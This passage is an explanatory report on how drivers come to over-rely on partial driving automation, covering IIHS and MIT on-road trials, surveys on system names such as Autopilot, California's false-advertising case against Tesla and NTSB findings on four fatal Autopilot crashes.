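The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied drivers on real roads. They lent volunteers around Boston a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering and prompts drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers could use either system whenever they liked.

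Ten drivers took part in the first trial described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Disengagement meant handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel. At the start, drivers showed little or no difference in disengagement between driving by hand and driving with automation. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start.

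Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed those ten drivers as group A and added ten drivers in group B and nine in group C. Analysts used video to code how much of the time each driver spent on other activities that needed eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's screen, eating or grooming. They included only driving above 25 miles per hour on limited-access roads, such as motorways.

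| Share of driving time | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted, driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted, driving by hand, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Distracted, Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted, Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel, Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
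| Both hands off the wheel, Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The behavior of groups A and B largely fit the account of gradual complacency. At first, they were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when they drove by hand, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. In the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group A also took their hands off the wheel much more, while group B almost never did.

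Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning. They also used it far more, averaging two hours each in the analysed footage from the first fortnight, compared with about ten minutes in group A and 14 in group B, so they may have gone through the same change within a few days. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, another version of the study, similarly suggests that extensive driving on roads where the system performs well may explain the early distraction.

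The groups also differed in their software and training. Volvo dealers updated the software between groups, and after the first update the steering stayed on more continuously. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the team could not be sure the updates had caused the differences in behaviour. Groups A and B were taught mainly how the systems worked and what their limits were, while group C heard about the benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate them. Drivers who start with a more favourable impression of a system might feel less need to test it before they pick up a phone.

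Some of these figures are based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use across ten people, or roughly nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming and handling objects, and their use of phones and screens fell. In group A, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 3.3 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 11.2, which just includes no change. The increase in hands-off driving was statistically significant.

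Drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist. Someone might have switched it on because she wanted to eat a sandwich, in which case the automation gave her an opportunity to be distracted rather than gradually wearing down her attention. This would explain some of the difference between Pilot Assist and driving by hand. It explains the increase over time less well, unless drivers learned to use the system this way. That would itself suggest they had come to rely on it to watch the road.

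A driver the study counts as distracted may still be monitoring the road, for example by looking ahead while drinking coffee. But distractions in group C lasted 18 to 19 seconds on average with Pilot Assist, long enough for a car at the study's average speed of 62 miles per hour to travel about half a kilometre.

IIHS and the AgeLab also followed 14 people who had never used Autopilot or any other partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They counted how often the drivers triggered the car's attention reminders, stronger warnings and emergency slowdowns. These counts are hard to interpret, because a driver who triggers fewer reminders may be watching the road more closely or may just have learned how long she can look away before triggering one.

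Findings on partial automation are mixed, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to carry out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not. Results on mental workload also differed, with some studies finding about the same workload as in manual driving. The study of 29 volunteers in two borrowed Volvos cannot show how drivers in general behave, especially since its three groups behaved so differently from one another.

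### Whether complacency explains anything

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not prove that a person was complacent. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked the machine less often than a good monitor would have.

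Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, an everyday label that people mistake for a scientific explanation. After an accident, an investigator may say that the operator missed the warning signs because of complacency. If the only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the signs, the explanation is circular, and no evidence could count against it. An investigator who accepts it may also end the inquiry too soon, without asking whether the display was hard to read.

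This criticism applies only partly to the 1993 experiment. It compared people under controlled conditions, so it showed that the pattern of a machine's reliability affects how many failures people catch. But the number of failures they caught does not show how often they looked or how often they should have looked. People whose machine had constant reliability may have monitored it too little, or people whose machine had changing reliability may have monitored it too much and neglected their other tasks.

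One part of the result is harder to explain as sensible behaviour. People whose automation is always unreliable have more reason to check it than people whose automation is that unreliable only half the time. If the first group, taken alone, also caught a smaller share of the failures, they were dividing their attention badly.

To answer Moray and Inagaki properly, researchers need to set a standard for how often a driver should look before any failure happens. Suppose a car's steering fails on a bend and the car will leave its lane in four seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to take the wheel and correct the course, she has to notice within 2.5 seconds. If she looks up briefly every two seconds, she will always look in time, but if she looks up every ten seconds, she will do so in only about a quarter of such failures, assuming they happen at random moments. How often she should look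 then depends on how common such failures are, how serious they are and what else she has to watch, including her mirrors.

Researchers could then record where drivers look and compare it with the standard. A driver who looked every two seconds and still missed the failure would not have been complacent. She might have mistaken the drift for normal steering, which would point to a problem with the car's display or her training. Looking only every ten seconds would count as too little monitoring even if the car never failed. This would remove the circularity, because researchers would judge complacency by how drivers monitored the car rather than by the accident.

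The Volvo trials come closer to this than the 1993 experiment because they recorded what drivers did when nothing went wrong. Volvo's instruction to keep a hand on the wheel also provides a rough standard. Group A fell short of it in the second fortnight, when their hands-off spells with Pilot Assist lasted 11 seconds on average. But the instruction is a general rule, not one calculated from how the system fails, so it doesn't measure how much danger those spells added.

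Hardly anyone might be able to meet a proper standard of monitoring, either. If safety requires a driver to check the road every two seconds for three hours while the car makes no mistakes, Bainbridge's argument suggests that most people will fail, however conscientious they are. They would still be complacent by the definition used here, because they would be monitoring less than the danger required. But the designers would have given them a job that people cannot do, which is what Parasuraman and Riley meant by abuse of automation.

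## How product names and advertising shape drivers' expectations

The Volvo drivers who had heard mainly about the benefits of Pilot Assist may have decided how much the car could do before they had used the system much. Most buyers start with some idea of what a system can do, based on its name, advertisements and public statements by the company's executives. In Lee and See's terms, this information is more about the system's purpose than its performance, but a driver has little other information on her first trip.

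The owner's manual could correct a false impression if drivers read and remembered it. Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody" in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

The dashboard display is harder to ignore, but drivers can misread it. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. On its display, a car icon turns green when the system detects a vehicle ahead, and a steering wheel icon turns grey when the system stops steering. Half the volunteers first had a short lesson on the icons. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect. Most of the untrained volunteers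 also had trouble telling when the system wasn't steering. The lesson helped many people with this, but they often couldn't explain why the steering had stopped, and without knowing the reason, a driver can't predict when it will happen again.

Mercedes-Benz called that Level 2 system Drive Pilot and later reused the name for its Level 3 system. A driver who learned in the newer car that she could stop supervising would be in danger if she assumed the same of the older one.

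### Five names for Level 2 systems

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name*, tested how much drivers infer from a name alone. In 2018, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers and asked each about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random. They gave the name of each system but not the carmaker or any description, and asked which activities would be safe while it was operating. About 800 people answered for each name. In a 2019 talk, *Driving Automation Research Program*, Teoh gave the percentages who considered each activity safe.

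| Activity | Autopilot | Super Cruise | ProPilot Assist | Driving Assistant Plus | Traffic Jam Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 48% | 27% | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Foot not near the pedals | 37% | 37% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 29% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| Talking on a cellphone | 34% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
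| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The names each person heard were chosen at random, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the differences between the columns. With 800 answers per name, sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about five percentage points, and Autopilot led the next name by 15 points on taking hands off the wheel. Of the five systems, only Cadillac's Super Cruise did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it tracked their eyes with a camera instead. Yet based on the names alone, far more people would have let go with Autopilot than with Super Cruise.

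It is less clear why the name Autopilot had this effect. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's system, even though the interviewers did not mention the company. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has claimed for more than ten years that a Tesla can drive itself as safely as a human, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026). If such claims influenced respondents, a more modest name might help only until it acquired the same reputation.

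The respondents also gave their opinions by telephone, and few of them had driven the systems they were asked about. Someone who says it would be safe to let go of the wheel may still grip it tightly when the car first steers itself round a bend.

### One system described in two ways

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by an American motoring association, ran an on-road experiment with 90 people from the Washington, D.C., area who had never driven a car with Level 2 automation (*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, 2020). Half learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names were invented for the same system, Super Cruise,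 and neither set of material left out important safety information or included anything false.

The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the system would respond to a construction worker in the road or to a vehicle moving into the car's lane from the side. Both groups had been told explicitly in their material that the system could not respond to either. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to talk on a phone while using the system.

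Everyone then drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a divided highway, with a researcher in the front passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. At the road's 60-mile-per-hour limit, a car travels about 134 metres in that time. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the slow responses are better evidence than the time spent with hands off the wheel that these drivers expected too much of the car.

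Many of the differences in understanding and confidence lasted through the drive, and some grew. An uneventful trip would not have corrected them.

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the name, because drivers saw different training material for each name. Researchers could find out by adding a group that learned about AutonoDrive from the cautious material and a group that learned about DriveAssist from the enthusiastic material. The experiment does show that a company can give drivers every warning they need and still leave many of them with false beliefs, depending on what it emphasises.

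### What regular users believe

Owners have driven much more than 31 miles, so they have had more chance to correct their first impressions. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports an IIHS survey of 604 owners, conducted between January and November 2021. One question was whether users had ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself while they weren't watching the road.

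| Answer | Super Cruise (200 users) | Autopilot (202 users) | ProPILOT Assist (202 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable not watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Texting is safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, system on | 54% | 44% | 22% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, system off | 12% | 19% | 10% |
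| Have had to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 48% | 23% |

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) slightly overstates the first row when it describes users as comfortable treating their cars as "fully self-driving", since most of these people had particular roads in mind. Among the comfortable Super Cruise users, 95% named free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways, and only 13% named major roads with traffic lights. Autopilot users were less selective. About half of the comfortable ones included roads with traffic lights, or roughly one in five of all the Autopilot users surveyed.

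The names rank differently here than in the telephone survey. Super Cruise sounded fairly modest to people who knew only its name, but its users were the most willing to stop watching. The system's hands-free design may have influenced them more than its name did, since regular users know much more about a system than what it is called.

Mueller and colleagues warn that they cannot separate the effects of a system's design from differences between its owners. A quarter of the Autopilot users were under 35, compared with 4% of the Super Cruise users, and people who are relaxed about automation may be more likely to buy a Tesla. The survey method also varied across the three groups. Two-thirds of the Autopilot users responded online, whereas nine in ten Super Cruise users spoke to an interviewer, which may have made some people less willing to admit bad habits.

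Some of the smaller percentages are not credible. In the Autopilot group, 6% said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off. A few respondents were evidently careless or joking, so the 10% who reported sleeping with Autopilot on should not be taken literally either. Careless or joking answers could not explain a figure as large as 42%.

Those 42% were describing Autopilot as it was in 2021, and their answers do not apply to owners of FSD (Supervised). FSD's owners see it succeed at many more tasks, so they might expect more of it than Autopilot users did, or they might supervise it more closely because it does riskier things. Finding out which would require a survey of FSD owners.

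### California's case against Tesla

California bars companies from advertising a car as autonomous unless it meets the state's legal definition. In May 2021 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, confirmed that it was reviewing Tesla's marketing. Tesla was then selling a $10,000 option called "Full Self-Driving" on its website, where it also told buyers that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous" (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2021).

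The California DMV filed its *Accusation* (2022) against Tesla in July 2022, although its later press releases date the charges to November 2023. The department objected to the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, and to Tesla's statement that it had designed the system to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this when Tesla published the statement, and the department said they still could not.

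Tesla had told drivers to supervise, and it long maintained that the name Autopilot referred to aircraft systems that do most of the flying but still need a pilot. The comparison is accurate, but it helps only drivers who know what pilots do while the autopilot is on. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla also argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 without acting, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech. In June 2024 an administrative judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla must face California's false marketing claims concerning Autopilot* (2024).

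After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the administrative law judge concluded that both names were misleading and violated state law. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the judge's reasoning. The judge found that a reasonable person could take "Autopilot" to mean that the car did not need constant attention, though the judge did not consider the name unambiguously false. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that "no reasonable person" would think the phrase meant the car fully drove itself. It had also called the line about no action being required a statement of future intent, but the judge rejected this because Tesla had written the line in the present tense.

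Tesla's argument about the reasonable person is hard to reconcile with the research. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, people read that a car could not detect hazards and still believed that it could, even though nobody had told them it was fully self-driving.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) on 16 December. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the department would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

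Tesla then stopped using the word Autopilot in its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that it would not suspend the licence. Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) notes that Tesla went further than the order required by dropping the Autopilot product in the United States and Canada.

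Tesla had sued the department four days before that announcement. In the suit, the latest known stage of the case, Tesla asks the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate an order that it says "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). If Tesla wins, it will no longer be bound by the finding that its old names were misleading.

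Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decertified a class action by customers who sued Tesla over its self-driving claims, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The California judge could ask what a reasonable person would make of an advertisement, but the customers' lawyers had to find out what the customers had seen. Anyone who wants to know whether advertising caused a particular driver's overtrust has to do the same for that driver.

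### After the name Autopilot

When the federal regulator NHTSA closed its defect investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it also criticised the name, saying it could lead drivers to think the automation was more capable than it was and to trust it too much. It noted that other carmakers tended to use words such as "assist". The telephone survey gives some support for using such words, but answers to the question about taking hands off the wheel differed by 12 percentage points between ProPilot Assist and Traffic Jam Assist, so the rest of the name matters too.

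In the United States, Tesla now sells a system called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a name that contradicts itself. In Europe, where Tesla is seeking approval country by country, it has renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", which avoids the contradiction. Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026 and stated that a vehicle with it "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

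Comparing American and European owners would not clearly show whether the new name makes drivers more careful. The version that the Dutch approved is more restrictive than the American one, so any difference in behaviour could come from the software. Repeating Teoh's telephone survey with the old and new names would at least show whether people who know nothing else about the system expect less of it under the new name.

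## Four fatal crashes with Autopilot engaged

Surveys can show that many drivers expected too much of Autopilot, but four fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019 left unusually detailed evidence of what individual drivers did on the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated three of them, near Williston, Florida, in Mountain View, California, and in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident without assigning blame, and US law bars litigants from using its reports in a lawsuit for damages. A jury had to decide who was at fault in the fourth crash, near Key Largo, Florida.

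### Williston, May 2016

On a clear, dry afternoon, Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was driving a Tesla Model S east on US-27A. The highway has four lanes and a median, but side roads and driveways open onto it, and vehicles turning left cross the oncoming lanes. A truck coming the other way turned left in front of Brown, who was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. Neither he nor the car braked, and the Tesla went under the trailer. The collision sheared off the car's roof and killed him.

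Autopilot never identified the truck, so it did not slow down, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing it. This was normal at the time, as none of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed their emergency brakes for crossing traffic. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

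Brown's trip had lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. In those 37 minutes the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. He may have touched it for longer, because the car senses only torque, the turning force on the wheel. The weight of a resting hand is usually enough to register, but not always.

The 25 seconds consisted of seven separate contacts, each after a warning. When the car had gone too long without detecting his hands, it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel", and if he did not respond, it sounded a chime. Brown received the message seven times and the chime six times. He always responded before the second, louder chime, held the wheel for less than four seconds on average, and let go again. He seems to have learned how little the car required of him. Above 45 mph, the software allowed between one and five minutes before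 the first message, depending on conditions. His longest stretch between alerts without detected hands was nearly six minutes.

Nobody knows what the driver was doing instead of watching the road. Investigators found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and his phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash. His phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for a conclusive examination. His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph.

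The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. A witness saw the Tesla come over a crest before the truck began to turn, so the truck did not block the road for all of that time. The NTSB still concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash. Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) reports that Brown's family described a "small window of time" in which neither he nor the car detected the truck, and said the car was not to blame.

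Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. But the software let Brown use it on US-27A and, earlier in the trip, on a two-lane road with no central divider. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, pointed out that the manual's wording was ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway. He also doubted that many owners read the manual.

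The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The truck driver had marijuana in his blood, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him. Tesla responded that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and promised to keep telling customers that it was not fully self-driving.

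### Delray Beach, March 2019

Nearly three years later, a 50-year-old man in a Tesla Model 3 died in much the same way on US 441 in Delray Beach. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a truck pulling out of a farm driveway and the Tesla passing under its trailer, which again sheared off the roof.

| | Williston | Delray Beach |
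|---|---|---|
| Road | Four lanes, divided, with cross traffic | Four lanes, divided, with cross traffic |
| Speed | 74 mph in a 65 mph zone | 69 mph in a 55 mph zone |
| Light | Clear afternoon | Before dawn |
| What the truck did | Turned left across the car's lanes | Crossed from a driveway without fully stopping at the stop sign |
| Autopilot on continuously before impact | About 6 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
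| Last sign of the driver | Changed the cruise speed 1 minute 51 seconds before impact | Torque on the wheel 7.7 seconds before impact |
| Hands-off warnings | Seven messages, six of them followed by a chime | None |
| Braking or steering to avoid the truck | None | None |

After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time that drivers could go without touching the wheel before a warning, and made Autosteer lock out drivers who needed too many reminders. At 69 mph, the first warning now came after about 25 seconds. The driver in Delray Beach died less than ten seconds after switching on Autosteer, too soon to get a warning.

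The car still could not handle a crossing truck. Tesla told the NTSB that Autopilot's vision system had not consistently tracked the truck, and that the camera and radar had never both confirmed an object ahead. The emergency brakes needed that confirmation to activate, and Tesla had also not designed them for crossing traffic.

Autopilot still worked on roads outside its operational design domain, such as US 441, which had 34 side roads and driveways joining it in the five miles around the crash site. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. Only Tesla did not formally respond. During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

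Tesla's position is consistent with the SAE definition of Level 2. But it relies on drivers to know that a car that steers well on US 441 may not detect a truck crossing the highway, and the steering gives them no sign of this.

The NTSB again blamed the crash on a truck driver's failure to yield and a car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It went further than it had at Williston, also citing among the contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify that carmakers had built in such limits. NHTSA had told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would act if it found a defect.

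### Mountain View, March 2018

In both Florida crashes, another driver created the hazard and Autopilot failed to detect it, but in Mountain View, Autopilot itself steered the car into danger. A 38-year-old software engineer was driving a Tesla Model X on US-101, a freeway with a 65 mph limit, to his job at Apple. Where an exit lane splits off to the left, the lane lines spread apart to form a triangle of empty pavement. The triangle ends at a concrete barrier with a crash cushion in front of it.

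The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data. About 5.9 seconds before the crash, Autosteer turned the car left towards the triangle. Two seconds later the car was fully inside it and no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so the cruise control accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The car struck the cushion at 71 mph. The driver did not brake or steer, and the car gave no collision warning. He died in hospital that afternoon.

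The line on the right of the triangle had faded. Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had probably lost track of its lane briefly or picked up the stronger line on the left. Tesla had not designed the collision warning or the emergency brakes to detect a crash cushion, and NHTSA did not require Tesla to do so.

Measured by torque on the steering wheel, this driver was much more engaged than Brown. Autopilot was on for over three-quarters of the 28-minute trip, including the last 19 minutes, and it detected torque for about two-thirds of that time. He received two visual warnings in the last 19 minutes, one of which escalated to a chime. But the car detected no torque in the final six seconds, and on that road it would not have issued another warning for three minutes.

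His attention was probably on his phone. A strategy game was open in the foreground when the car crashed, and in the preceding 11 minutes the phone had transferred data at a rate typical of online play. The NTSB could not establish whether he was holding the phone. According to the phone's logs, the game was in use between 9 and 10 a.m. every day that week, during his commute to work. His wife told investigators that he loved such games but never played while driving.

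He also knew that Autopilot was unreliable at that exit. His family and a friend said it had steered him towards the triangle many times, and four days before the crash he texted the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB examined 15 days of data from his car and found two incidents that appeared to match, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

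The NTSB concluded that a working crash cushion would most likely have saved the Tesla driver's life. The cushion collapses to absorb the force of an impact and then needs replacing. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had hit it at more than 75 mph, and the Prius driver had survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage to the state's transportation department. The department's workers discovered it three days before the Tesla crash but had not yet replaced the cushion.

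The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by Autopilot steering the car out of its lane, due to the system's limitations, and by the driver's lack of response. It attributed his lack of response to distraction, likely from the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, and that the unrepaired cushion contributed to the severity of his injuries.

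### Key Largo and Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged on a dark, rural road near Key Largo. The road ended at a T intersection, where his car ran the stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe whose occupants were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up off the floor, according to Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025).

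Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot should have prevented the crash and that Tesla had deceptively marketed it as more capable than it was. They also said Tesla should have fitted better sensors, according to Exlitem, a commercial database of verdicts. Tesla denied that the car was defective. It said it warns every owner to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, and that McGee alone was at fault.

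Tesla also stressed that McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which it said overrode Autopilot. A driver using Autopilot can press the accelerator to exceed the cruise control's set speed, and the car slows again only when the driver releases the pedal. If McGee was pressing the pedal throughout, the cruise control was not controlling his speed when he reached the stop sign. This does not settle whether the car should have warned him or refused to operate Autopilot on that road.

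On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It held Tesla's technology partly to blame for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for not warning him that the road was ending, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence's side, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

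The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Jurors were instructed to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its financial resources when setting the punitive award, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

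The two sides disagreed about how much of this Tesla would owe even if the verdict stood. Before the trial, they had agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce its total to $172 million, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The plaintiffs say it means three times all the compensatory damages, or about $387 million, so the cap would not affect the award.

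Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. At the end of August 2025, its lawyers asked the judge to throw the verdict out, arguing that references to Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

### Whether the drivers overtrusted Autopilot

The NTSB found overreliance in all three of the crashes it investigated, but a driver can overrely on a system without overtrusting it. The evidence of overreliance is strong at Williston, where Brown left the steering to the car for nearly the whole trip, but his reason is less clear. The NTSB wrote that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it. He probably overtrusted Autopilot if he did not know that it could miss crossing traffic, but if he knew and looked away anyway, he was taking a risk with a system he understood. His eight speeding violations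 in about five years make the second possibility harder to dismiss.

The NTSB's findings on Brown are also difficult to reconcile. It said investigators could not determine why he was inattentive, yet in its probable cause it attributed his inattention to overreliance. Perhaps the NTSB meant that it did not know what he was looking at, but could infer from his hands being off the wheel that he had stopped supervising. That is reasonable, although a driver with his hands in his lap may still be watching the road.

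The case for overtrust is weakest in the Delray Beach crash. The driver had used Autopilot for less than ten seconds on that stretch, so a long uneventful drive could not have lulled him. The NTSB inferred from 7.7 seconds without torque on the wheel and his failure to react that he was disengaged, "likely due to overreliance". This is close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised.

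Security video helps to estimate how inattentive the driver must have been. It shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck began to cross after that. When it did, the Tesla was at most about 123 metres away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would have needed about 114 metres to stop. An attentive driver might therefore only just have stopped in time, but would at least have begun to brake. This driver did not, so he probably failed to recognise the danger for at least 2.5 seconds. People look away from the road for that long in ordinary cars too.

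His wife said he was vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. He had owned the car for less than three months, but some of the Volvo drivers around Boston became much more distracted within one month. The torque on the wheel stopped about two seconds after he switched on Autosteer. He may have come to trust the car through experience, or he may have switched on Autosteer to free his hands for something he had already decided to do.

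The Mountain View driver's expectations are better documented, and they do not fit a simple account of overtrust. He had told people that Autopilot steered towards the barrier. He kept relying on it, much as the volunteers in the staged fire followed a robot they had seen get lost, but he had seen the same failure at the same place. He may have lost track of where he was while playing the game. The car also seems to have passed the exit safely on most mornings, which could have made another failure seem unlikely. Or he may have expected the car to fail sometimes and trusted himself to catch it, as he had before. In that case he overestimated his own monitoring more than the car's reliability.

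Of the four drivers, only McGee survived to explain what he had expected the car to do. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much, and had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. The car did neither, so this was overtrust by definition. However, he gave this account after the crash, and saying he trusted the car too much shifts some of the responsibility to its maker. The jury's 33% is a share of legal fault, so it doesn't measure the effect of his trust.

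Even a driver who overtrusted Autopilot might have crashed without it. McGee dropped his phone by accident, and drivers also reach for dropped phones in cars without automation. If he had been steering by hand, he might have waited until he stopped to pick it up, or he might have bent down anyway and run the same stop sign. His testimony makes it more plausible that he would have waited, but cannot prove it.

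The engineer in Mountain View might have played his game even in a car without Autopilot. On all five days that week, Autopilot was on while the game was in use, which suggests that he played when the car was steering. But if Autopilot was usually on for three-quarters of his commute, as it was on the last day, the two would coincide on all five days by chance about one time in four. A distracted driver steering by hand can also drift out of his lane, but Autopilot certainly changed the path of this car by turning the wheel towards the barrier.

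Autopilot's effect on behaviour is clearest in the Williston crash. Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds during 37 minutes of driving with Autopilot on, which would be impossible in a car without automation. He could still have looked away at the wrong moment in an ordinary car. To measure how much more often he looked away with Autopilot on, investigators would have needed recordings of his eyes with it on and off, but his car had no camera pointed at him.

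## What federal crash counts show and what they cannot show

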